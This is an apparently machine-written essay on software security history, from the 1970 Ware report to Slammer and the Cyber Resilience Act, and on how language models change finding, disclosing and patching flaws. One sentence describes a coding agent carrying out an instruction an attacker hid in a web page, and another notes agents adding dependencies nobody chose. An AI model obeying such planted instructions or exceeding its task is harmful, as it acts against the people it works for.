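# Software Security Before and After Generative AI: Old Weaknesses and the Balance Between Attackers and Defenders

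## How software becomes vulnerable, and the three claims to be tested

Software security deals with flaws that let someone do what a program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files, taking over a machine or stopping a service. People have written such flaws for as long as they have written software, and any program of moderate size probably contains some. In the 2020s, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to write a growing share of the world's code. The same models can search code for flaws, repair them and build attacks that exploit them. Whether this makes software safer or more dangerous depends on which stages in the life of a flaw the models affect.

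### One flaw, from first draft to last patch

In a hypothetical example, a volunteer writes a small library in the programming language C that reads the captions stored inside photo files. The code reserves 32 bytes of memory for the caption and copies the caption there. Most captions fit, and the volunteer forgets to make the program check their length. If a caption is 500 bytes long, the program writes the first 32 bytes in the reserved space and the other 468 over whatever is next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction the computer should run next. Because whoever made the photo chose those bytes, they may be able to control what the computer does.

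Ordinary photos open correctly, so the tests pass and the library ships with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break its security. This one is a memory-safety error, in which the program reads or writes memory it should not. An exploit is a program or input that uses the vulnerability, here a photo with a carefully built caption. Nobody ever builds an exploit for many vulnerabilities, because causing a crash is much easier than taking control. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. One is a memory-safety error in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, whose code copied input of any length into a 32-byte space.

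Other programmers adopt the caption library to save themselves work. A photo-album component uses it, and an online shop uses the component, though nobody at the shop has heard of the library. The library is now a dependency of both, meaning software written by others that a program needs, directly or through another dependency.

Three years later, a security researcher feeds the library malformed photos and it crashes. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets out her options. She can negotiate privately with the developer and perhaps tell nobody else (direct disclosure), or publish everything at once, possibly without warning the developer (full disclosure). The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder, the developer and often an intermediary agree on a repair before the public learns the details, and the developer gets a fixed time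 to produce it. The best-known intermediary is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

In the invented case, on 1 March the researcher writes privately to the library's maintainer, the person who reviews and releases changes to it. The maintainer reproduces the crash, writes a patch (a change to the code that fixes the flaw) that rejects any caption longer than 32 bytes, and releases the new version on 12 April, day 42. The flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Some flaws never get one because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice, as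 Anthropic reports happened with flaws it found. CVE counts therefore miss some of the flaws that people find and fix.

Vulnerabilities are usually patched before they are disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced 312 vulnerabilities and found that 268 had a fix before disclosure. If attackers had used the caption flaw in March, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is available. From 12 April it is an n-day, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still present wherever nobody has installed the patch.

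A fix may have to reach many products, and some update late or never. The album component's developers take the new version within a week, but the shop updates in the autumn, and an old photo kiosk never does. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, separates two delays. The "patch gap" runs from the release of a fix to the moment a user installs it. Before that comes an "upstream patch gap", in which the original developer has a fix but the makers of dependent products have not yet built it in. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running table of the flaws the team has reported, shows fix times in 2026 ranging from the same day, for the font library FreeType, to 101 days, for a flaw in the PowerVR graphics line. Records of when fixes reach users are poor. For most of the fixed flaws, the table lists the first user device known to have received the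 fix as "Unknown".

Attackers read patches to find out what they fix. Anyone who compares the old caption library with the new one sees a single added length check and knows what was missing. Google Project Zero (2019) therefore treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled a security fix, and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies the same rule to any published patch. When the maintainer releases a fix to protect the users who update, it also informs people who would attack those who haven't.

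### Ninety days, and why the number is falling

The customary deadline in coordinated disclosure is 90 days from the private report. It grew out of Google's experience of letting vendors decide when to publish. Google's researchers did this for over a decade, and Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Deadlines worked better. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 reports and had published 95 of them without a patch, so about 95.5 per cent were fixed in time, including those fixed within a 14-day grace period. The figure counts a bug as fixed once a patch exists, which is some time before users have it.

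The 90-day disclosure deadline was never universal. CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would disclose vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that limit. VulnCheck, a security company, allows 120 days. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, both prominent finders of vulnerabilities, shortened their deadlines within the same week, and both gave AI as the reason. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would go from 90 days to 60 and then 30. Three days later, Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

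| Who publishes | Days from private report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | may be earlier |
| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 |
| Silvanovich (for Project Zero) | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 (high and critical severity) or 45 (others) | 7 |

According to Anthropic, the old deadline rested on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. The second assumption matters more. If only the researcher and the maintainer know about the caption flaw, a slow repair does little harm, but if someone else with the same model can find it next week, every day of secrecy mainly helps that person. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a recent case in which the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model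 to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs a great many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently.

The caption flaw shows how much the deadline matters. Its patch arrived on day 42. Until November 2026, Project Zero published details 30 days after a timely patch, which would have been 12 May. Under the present rule, which Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* illustrates with similar calculations, it publishes them on day 90, 30 May, whatever the maintainer does. Under the 30-day rule of 2028, it would publish them on 31 March, twelve days before the patch. Anthropic's new deadline would also pass before the patch arrived, unless Anthropic granted the 14-day extension described in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, in which case the patch would arrive two days early. Project Zero is shortening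 its deadline in stages because vendors worried that details would be published before patches were ready, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they could not meet.

### Where language models come in

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and code, that generates text or code on request. A coding assistant is a language model that writes or changes code for a programmer. The simpler kind, which *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) calls a copilot, makes suggestions and answers questions while the programmer stays in control. A coding agent is an assistant that carries out whole tasks. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Agents also install packages when a task seems to need them,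 as *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out, so an agent can add a dependency that no person chose. Agents already work on real projects. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 proposed code changes that five agents submitted to some 61,000 projects in six months.

Models can act at nearly every step of the caption story. An assistant could have left out the length check or included it. An agent building the shop could have added the library on its own. A model could have found the flaw in the first week, for the researcher or for a thief, and drafted both the report and the patch. Models could also have overwhelmed the maintainer with worthless reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of a large bug-hunting effort, says that maintainers face a "deluge" of poor AI-generated reports. A model can also read the finished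 patch and work out an exploit from it.

Models probably help least with installing patches. Rolling out a patch takes coordination between teams and care not to break anything, so the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) counts it among the defensive tasks that are harder to speed up than an attacker's work.

### Three claims that could turn out false

The *predating claim* is that the main security weaknesses of software engineering existed before generative AI. "Weaknesses" includes both bugs, such as a missing length check, and habits, such as not knowing what one's software contains or updating it only once a year. The claim can be tested by identifying the causes of most serious vulnerabilities and break-ins today and looking for them in records from before about 2022. It fails if a large share of these causes have no counterpart in those records, or if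 the counterparts were rare and easy to deal with, since then they were not the *main* weaknesses. The National Academies draw a parallel with the late 1990s, when people connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. That fits the claim, though a parallel drawn in hindsight is weaker evidence than a count.

The *amplification claim* is that generative AI mainly increases the number or effect of existing weaknesses and adds few new kinds. It would be false if AI amplified nothing: if assistants omitted length checks no more often than people do, total flaws did not rise, and attackers worked no faster. It would also be false if AI did a great deal of harm, but through flaws that could not exist without it, such as when a coding agent reads a web page and carries out an instruction that an attacker has hidden there. AI has so far mostly scaled up known methods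 of attack, which supports the claim, but only to the extent that the records are complete.

If "kind" is defined broadly enough, every flaw is of an old kind. "Acting on unchecked input", for example, describes both the long caption and the hidden instruction. A more useful test is whether the established repair still works. One line of code stops the long caption, but it is much less clear what stops the hidden instruction, because generative systems come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour, as the National Academies note. By that test the hidden instruction is new, although it resembles older flaws.

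The *balance claim* is that AI also strengthens defence, so the attacker–defender balance may move either way. This balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or limit the attack. Because "may" makes the claim hard to refute, it needs two testable parts. The first is that AI reduces the resources defenders need in practice, not just in tests, and that they repair flaws and install patches sooner. The second is that the direction of the shift depends on things people can change, such as how fast they patch and who gets the strongest models first. Evidence that defenders find far more flaws but fix them no sooner would count against the claim, as would evidence that one side has the advantage under every realistic set of conditions. The National Academies' own forecast, that attackers will probably gain in the near term and defenders may in the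 long term, is compatible with the claim.

### Three things "amplifies" can mean

People who say that AI amplifies old weaknesses may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

They may mean more flaws of the same kinds, which can happen even if AI code is no worse than human code. If assistants omit the length check as often as people do, but programmers with assistants ship three times as much code, three times as many checks will be missing. A study that compares flaws per thousand lines would miss this increase, so testing this reading requires measuring both the rate of flaws and the amount of code.

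They may mean that an organisation's existing bad habits now have larger effects. A company that merges changes without reading them will now merge more unread changes, while a company that reviews carefully may see little harm or even a benefit. If so, the gap between well-run and badly run organisations should widen, and an average over all companies could hide this completely.

Or they may mean faster exploitation of flaws already there. The volunteer's library would then be in more danger even if it contained no AI-written code. Project Zero's view of this risk has changed considerably. In its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, the team argued that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers, because turning a typical report into a working attack takes substantial further research. By November 2026, Silvanovich was writing that attackers can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately,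 and that zero time from patch to exploitation is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how they behave. This is an experienced team's judgement and it bears on policy, but it is not a measurement. The relevant measure is time-to-exploit, the time from public disclosure of a vulnerability to its first known use in an attack, which is negative when the attack comes first.

### Why one claim does not settle another

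The weaknesses are old, but AI could still make them either more or less dangerous. The missing length check could be fifty years old and still become far more dangerous in a single year if finding one used to take an expert a month and now takes a model an afternoon. It could also nearly disappear if maintainers run the same model over their code before release.

Amplification and balance are also separate claims. Suppose a company's programmers used to write 100 exploitable flaws a year and shipped them all. With AI assistants they write 200, but a model reviews every release and catches nine in ten, so only 20 reach users. Customers are better off even though AI has doubled the number of flaws written. Now suppose instead that the assistants help programmers avoid mistakes, so they write and ship only 50 flaws, but attackers exploit most of them within days, where they used to need months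 and rarely bothered. Customers may well be worse off, even with half as many flaws. The two claims overlap in one respect, because faster exploitation reduces the effort an attack takes and so directly affects the balance, but the outcome still depends on how much effort defence takes by then.

In May 2026 Anthropic described a situation between those two cases. The bottleneck in its project was now verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Anthropic expects models eventually to catch most such bugs before release, but it sees new risk in the period before then, when discovery is fast and patching is slow. It sells these models, so it has an interest in the optimistic part of the forecast. Its warning about the interim rests on the delays in the caption story, which existed before the models did.

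## The historical record from 1970 to 2022: warnings, worms and reforms

The oldest useful records for testing whether software's weaknesses predate generative AI come from the US military. In the 1960s the Department of Defense protected secrets on its computers mainly by locking the rooms they stood in. Then it began buying machines that many people used at once from terminals in different places, so software had to keep users out of each other's data. In 1967 the department set up a task force to find out how well software could do that.

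### Two reports for the Pentagon

The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) is usually called the Ware report after Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, who chaired the task force. The task force concluded that existing technology could acceptably protect a computer if all its users had security clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not if it also served uncleared users over ordinary lines. Any computer on today's internet is roughly in the second situation.

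The problem lay largely in the operating system, the software that runs all the other programs. Operating systems were already too large to test under every condition. The task force thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that designers had not foreseen and an attacker might deliberately look for. Security would cost least if designers planned for it before building anything. The task force also listed staff and their procedures among the places where secrets could leak. *Ware to Start?*, a paper on teaching computer security, found the diagnosis still valid some thirty years later. The department classified the report although, according to a notice at the front, it contains nothing missing from a well-stocked technical library. Rand's public edition, edited by Ware, is dated October 1979.

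In 1972 the Air Force received a blunter report from a panel run by the consultant James Anderson's company. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that designers had built controls only against accidents because they dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were. He saw little chance of adding real security afterwards. Expert teams had tried to break into a number of systems, and as far as the panel knew, every team had succeeded.

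The panel proposed a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of permissions. It works only if nobody can tamper with it, no request can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system then in military use, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse and test completely.

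Anderson's panel also estimated what each side would have to spend on a single type of system, an early attempt to put numbers on the attacker–defender balance:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns the whole system | $10 million | "blocked" |

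Half a million dollars of patching would raise an attacker's costs by $5,000. These figures are guesses by people who were asking the Air Force for money, and "blocked" was only what they hoped for. But the guesses drew on a real case, in which a manufacturer and a customer spent ten to fifteen person-years making more than 250 changes to a large system after a successful break-in. A second break-in, on the repaired system, took less than one person-week.

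The panel called such patching futile, but it was applying the Air Force's standard, which required that people with different clearances be able to share one machine safely. An online shop needs much less security than that.

The panel also observed that computer sites installed the manufacturer's updates without question, so an attacker could use an update to plant a trap door, a hidden way round the security controls. It knew of no such attack. Nearly fifty years later, attackers reached the customers of the software company SolarWinds this way.

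The study also described a flaw closely related to the one in the caption library. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes its account of an operating system routine that copied data without properly checking the addresses, so that a user could overwrite part of the system and "seize control of the machine". The caption library instead fails to check how long the data is, a flaw programmers call a buffer overflow. The blog uses the case to show the harm done by secrecy, because compilers and operating systems acquired defences after a hacker called Aleph One discussed the technique openly in 1996.

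### Multics and its missing overflows

In 1974 two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, published a report on a security test of Multics, which they described as the most secure operating system the industry then offered. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted the report with a commentary on what had happened since.

They had planned to find one flaw in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, using less than half of one person's time, and they found more. In a newer version of Multics, they identified, confirmed and exploited a flaw in under five hours of work. On 14 September 1973 they used it to put an illegal message on the operator's console at a plant of the manufacturer, Honeywell, which did not identify the cause until March 1974.

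They also planted a trap door in the development system at MIT and confirmed that Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon. They had left out one instruction it needed to be dangerous. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it for about a year, until an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error.

Multics had few buffer overflows. Its developers wrote it in PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the finished program cuts off whatever does not fit. A caption library in PL/I would have stored the first 32 bytes of the 500 and dropped the rest. The hardware also blocked data from running as a program, which defeats most attacks of this kind even when an overflow happens. Multics therefore had good remedies for overflows in the early 1970s, but much of the industry then moved to languages and machines that lacked them. Karger and Schell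 trace the general neglect of security to the makers of small and personal computers, who thought that a machine with one user needed little of it.

Multics had few users and attackers compared with Windows, so its published history probably omits some overflows. Still, the mechanism that prevented overflows is hard to dispute.

In 2002 Karger and Schell saw few if any fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, and they headed one part of their commentary "Security has gotten worse, not better". They were thus arguing twenty years before ChatGPT that the weaknesses were old, though they had a stake in their own earlier findings. They found it unthinkable that another thirty years, to 2032, could pass without either horrific disasters or properly secure products.

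### Principles in 1975, and a warning in 1991

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who had worked on Multics at MIT, set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two resemble James Anderson's conditions that the protection mechanism should be small and should check every access. A system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it, and each program should have only the permissions its task needs, so that an attacker who takes it over gains little. Security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Sensitive actions should require two separate approvals, users should share as little machinery as possible, and the controls should be easy enough that people use them correctly.

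These rules required no new technology, but many designers did not follow them. On Windows 95 and 98, which ran most home computers in the late 1990s, almost any program could change anything on the machine.

*Computers at Risk* (1991), from the US National Research Council, brought the warnings to a wider public. Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on cybersecurity in the White House, calls it the first report on how security had to adapt to the internet (*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, 2026). One of its annexes described well-funded, well-staffed attackers who would wait patiently and exploit a break-in for long-term gain. Healey considers "advanced persistent threat" a newer name for the same adversary.

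### From the Morris worm to SQL Slammer

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, caused the internet's first large outage by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. It infected about 6,000 machines. According to lecture slides from the University of San Francisco, one of its methods was to send an overlong message to fingerd, a small service on many computers that gave callers information about users. On VAX computers the message overflowed the memory reserved for it and made the machine start a new copy of the worm. The worm could not detect which type of computer it had reached, so it sent the same message to Sun machines, which crashed. It also got into accounts by guessing weak passwords.

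Buffer overflows remained common. In a 2000 paper summarised in *Buffer Overflows* (2015), Cowan and colleagues called them the most common form of security vulnerability of the previous ten years. Between 1999 and 2004, worms took down large parts of the internet every few months. Jackson State University's course slides, *CSC437 Fall2013 Module 5 Buffer Overflow Attacks* (2015), state that Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Sasser (2004) all used buffer overflows in Microsoft products, and that programmers knew how to prevent such overflows. Healey cites an estimate that the worms of those years cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars.

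SQL Slammer is the clearest case. Microsoft's database program, SQL Server 2000, included a service that let other computers find the databases on a machine. The service copied part of each incoming message into a fixed space without checking its length, the same mistake as in the caption library. Slammer was a single 376-byte message that overflowed this space, took over the machine, and made it send the same message to random addresses as fast as it could. Because the sender didn't have to wait for replies, network capacity was almost the only limit on the worm's speed.

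Microsoft released a patch in July 2002, six months before Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003. Many owners had not installed it, and some did not know they had the software, because other products included a version of it. Some of Microsoft's own machines were also unpatched. Healey writes that within ten minutes Slammer had scanned over 90 per cent of the internet and infected essentially every vulnerable machine. The damage came from the flood of messages it sent rather than from any destructive code.

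Healey was then on the security team of an investment bank, which cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched. The bank had a security operations team and a programme for managing vulnerabilities, and he thinks its defences should have been ample. Slammer used an n-day, and its victims had far longer to patch than Project Zero now expects anyone to get.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

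Security practice did improve at one company, at least. On 15 January 2002, a year before Slammer, Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft employees that security now came before new features, a policy he called Trustworthy Computing. According to Scott Shapiro's history *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, which Healey quotes, 8,500 employees then stopped developing features for Windows, and for two months security engineers retrained the staff to design secure software. If all of them stopped for the full two months, that was about 1,400 person-years, roughly a hundred times the effort spent on the failed repair that James Anderson's panel described.

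In 2004 Microsoft made its new practices compulsory under the name Security Development Lifecycle. Developers had to work out in advance how someone might attack a feature, run tools that look for dangerous code, and pass a security review before release. That year an update to Windows XP turned on the firewall by default, close to what Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended 29 years earlier.

It is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from this reform. Worms like Slammer became rarer after 2004, which Healey attributes partly to the reform and partly to a growing security industry. The professional criminals and spies who took over from amateurs also had less use for noisy worms. The reform took time to work. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all struck after Gates's email, through flaws in older code, and Blaster's flaw was still present in Windows Server 2003, which had gone through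 the new security review.

Better development also does not protect people who do not install patches. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. That same month, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in the open-source component Apache Struts that had also been patched in March.

### Why known remedies spread slowly

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the James Anderson of 1972), argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the main obstacles to security were economic. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, and many programs become more useful as more people use them. The first company to attract enough customers can win most of the market and keep it, because switching is expensive. Companies therefore have an incentive to ship early and fix security later.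 Strict security can even make a new platform lose its early lead, because the platform needs other companies to write programs for it and permission checks make that work harder.

Buyers cannot correct this, because they cannot judge how secure a product is. Suppose two database programs look alike, but the maker of one has spent an extra €20 a copy on finding overflows. Customers who can't tell the difference won't pay the extra €20, so that maker either loses money or stops looking for overflows. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market. Karger and Schell report that vendors in the computer industry said the market would not pay for high security, while customers said no mainstream vendor had ever offered them the choice. The National Academies give a similar account of the early internet, when companies could easily demonstrate what a product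 did but could hardly measure how secure it was.

Makers of insecure software also faced little legal liability, because their licences generally excluded it. Much of the harm fell on third parties anyway, as when one firm's infected database server flooded other organisations' networks. Ross Anderson liked to compare the problem to disputes over cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could usually leave the customer to prove the bank wrong, and they grew careless and suffered more fraud.

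Microsoft's reform is a partial counterexample to the theory, since no liability law forced it. Companies and policymakers pushed for it, with good reason after the Code Red worm. The reform still fits the theory in one respect, because by 2002 Microsoft had won its market and no longer needed to be first.

### Software quality and deceived people

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, draws the strongest conclusion from this history. FIA's *Easterly* (2025) reports that she told a finance-industry conference in November 2025 that the country has "a software quality problem" and not a cybersecurity problem. The University of Oxford's *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025), which announced a talk she gave the next day, states that the world has spent nearly forty years patching the same types of flaw that caused the crash of 1988. Easterly wants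 the law to make vendors liable for insecure products, and she expects AI to make it affordable to repair the old code underneath critical infrastructure.

The buffer overflow supports her point about the flaws, but many break-ins involve no such flaw. In 2021 criminals used a leaked password for a remote-access account to get into Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US east coast. Other attackers persuade an employee to open a file or hand over a login.

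Easterly answers that it is wrong to blame the intern who falls for a false email, and that customers should demand more from vendors instead. Her argument fits the Colonial case quite well, because requiring a second proof of identity would probably have stopped a thief who had only the password, but it fits less well when a clerk pays a false invoice after a convincing phone call. If every harmful mistake by a user counts as a defect in the product, no evidence could count against her argument. The benefit of better code depends on the share of break-ins that start with a flaw in code, which can be measured only from incident records.

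### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a legal duty for manufacturers of most products that contain software. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must now report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and fuller reports after that. Under the later duties, they will have to assess the risks, keep a list of the components they use, sell nothing with known exploitable vulnerabilities (subject to that risk assessment), fix flaws without delay, and supply security updates for a declared support period. Regulators will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5 per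 cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This makes it more expensive to ship first and fix later, and buyers learn at least how long the updates will last. The Act falls short of what Easterly asks for, because regulators enforce it and victims gain no general right to sue. The step that failed with Slammer was installing the patch. The Act requires automatic security updates by default where practicable, but users can still switch them off.

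Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law is already out of date. The European Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, about ten weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and he argues that it assumes people will find flaws slowly. A manufacturer shows that a product meets the rules only once, when it goes on sale. An AI system may find a serious flaw the following week, making the unchanged product easy to attack. His remedy is continuous defence by AI security systems, which his employer, Alias Robotics, develops. His criticism of the one-off assessment is a good one, but manufacturers must also fix flaws throughout the support period. That duty does not apply for another year, so he can only predict that they will fail to fix flaws quickly enough.

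### Healey's two ages

Healey divides this history into two periods. Until the early 2000s, widespread vulnerability caused most of the trouble, and attackers had little need to deceive anyone. From the mid-2000s, vulnerability and deception both mattered, as Microsoft's reforms removed easy targets while professional criminals and spies learned to hide inside networks for months. He expects AI to bring back something like the first period, with defenders struggling to patch tens of thousands of newly found flaws.

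Healey's own examples don't fit neatly into his first period. Of the ten worms he names, at least four (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Sobig and MyDoom) spread mainly because people opened email attachments that looked harmless. ILOVEYOU posed as a love letter. Healey might reply that he means the long, careful deception of spies, but he also lists three important cases of that from the same years, including the theft of $10 million from Citibank in 1994. He says that such cases were rarer and got less attention than they do now. They certainly got less attention. The White House's 2003 cybersecurity strategy mentioned Code Red and Nimda but not the espionage. It is much harder to know whether such cases were rarer, because good spies may never be found, unlike worms, which people notice within minutes.

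The second period is defined so broadly that little evidence could contradict it. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, set off a wave of intrusions in 2021 that required little deception, and Healey counts it as evidence that vulnerability still mattered. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that mass attacks on unpatched machines never stopped and that hidden, professional intrusions became much more prominent after about 2005.

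### Known problems and missing counts

The early reports show that experts knew of these weaknesses long before generative AI. By 1974, they had described unchecked copying of data, poisoned updates, systems too big to test, and patches that left other flaws in place. The reports don't establish how common these problems were. The Ware task force said it could not measure the risk in a given system. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that managers rarely released the details when testers broke into their computers, so even the experts saw only some of the cases. Later readers see a still narrower selection because people reprint the warnings that came true.

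The nearest thing to a count in this record is the share of published warnings that concerned overflows. According to the San Francisco slides, which date from some time after 2001, overflows accounted for over half of CERT/CC advisories. That supports calling the weaknesses that predate generative AI the "main" ones, but only among flaws that somebody found and published. A break-in with a guessed password, which the Morris worm had already shown to be practical, would usually not appear in such a count because it involved no flaw in the code.

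## Measurements of code and programmers before AI

The early warnings included few counts of flaws, partly because outsiders could rarely see a company's code. Open-source projects made counting possible because they publish their code with its version history, a record of every change and its date. Researchers can start from the change that fixed a flaw, look for the one that introduced it, and work out how long the flaw was in the code.

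### Dating a flaw

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, did this by hand for 140 flaws reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If it was not getting safer, systems built with less care presumably weren't either.

Tracing thousands of flaws to their origins by hand would be too slow, so Li and Paxson (2017) automated the work in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, which covers 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. For each patch, they used the "blame" command in Git, a version-control program, to find when each line that the patch deleted or altered had last been changed. They took the most recent of these dates as the flaw's beginning. This gives a minimum age for the flaw, because someone may have tidied up a flawed line years after the flaw appeared.

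The method would have missed the caption library's flaw, because the patch added a length check and deleted nothing, leaving no old line to look up. Li and Paxson left out such patches, which made up 22.8 per cent of the total. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) included many of them by also looking up the lines on either side of added code. It then averaged all the dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more lines. In the caption library, this would probably lead to the correct line, which copies the caption.

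Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced. Li and Paxson's method underestimated the average lifetime by 347 days, and Alexopoulos's overestimated it by 117 days. Alexopoulos's estimate for a single flaw was typically wrong by about two and a half years, so only averages are informative. Even an average over 20 flaws has a margin of error of about 13 months.

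| Study | Flaws | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | 140 in OpenBSD, 1998–2005 | median at least 2.6 years, for the 87 flaws present at the start |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 in 682 projects | more than 3 years for a third of them (minimum estimate) |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 in 11 large C and C++ projects | average 4.1 years, median 3.0 |

Flaws last much longer in some projects than in others. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that they lasted an average of about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. In Li and Paxson's data, severe flaws lasted about as long as minor ones, and the oldest flaw had been in Kerberos, a widely used login system, for over 21 years.

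The two large studies disagree about whether some kinds of flaw last longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 781 days for buffer overflows and 230 for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a search box. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences, but these disappeared when they analyzed Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. Some kinds of flaw were more common in projects where flaws of every kind lasted longer. That may also explain Li and Paxson's result, although they report that giving each project equal weight did not change it.

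### Flaws that nobody has found

All these figures cover only flaws that somebody found. Suppose programmers introduced 100 flaws in 2010 and had fixed 50 of them by 2020, after two years on average. A study in 2020 would report an average lifetime of two years. But the other 50 flaws would already be ten years old, so the average for all 100 would be at least six years.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an AI system found a flaw that had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years. The flaw was there for much of the period that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, but their two-year average for Chromium could not include it because it had not yet been found.

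The bias makes lifetimes look too short, so correcting it would strengthen the case for old weaknesses. It also makes trends hard to interpret. Of the OpenBSD flaws that predated the study, people reported 58 in its first half and 28 in its second. Ozment and Schechter took this as evidence that the old code was getting safer, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of the flaws that predated the study were still undiscovered. But reports also fall when people search less, and nobody recorded how hard they searched. Eric Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in three of four other operating systems.

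*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

Alexopoulos and colleagues reached a similar view by studying how old flaws were when developers fixed them. The average age rose by about 43 days a year. Developers were probably still adding flaws about as fast as before, because the distribution of ages stretched but kept its shape. If they had been adding fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, young flaws should have become scarce among the fixes, and the shape should have changed. However, the researchers saw signs in some projects, including Chromium, that the oldest code was maturing.

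### Memory-safety errors at Microsoft, in Chrome and in Android

The best-known measurement of the kinds of flaws programmers make comes from Microsoft (2019), which traced about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it gave a CVE each year to memory-safety errors. In a follow-up the same month, Microsoft said this was despite intense code review, training and automated checks. Bill Gates had sent his security email 17 years earlier. Microsoft thought the problem was getting worse as its code grew. The steady share alone does not prove that the reforms failed, because it would also stay steady if every kind of flaw became rarer at the same rate.

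Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same share, about 70 per cent, for 912 flaws of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of the memory-safety errors were "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. Microsoft's figure is not fully comparable because it covers every flaw with a CVE, whatever its severity.

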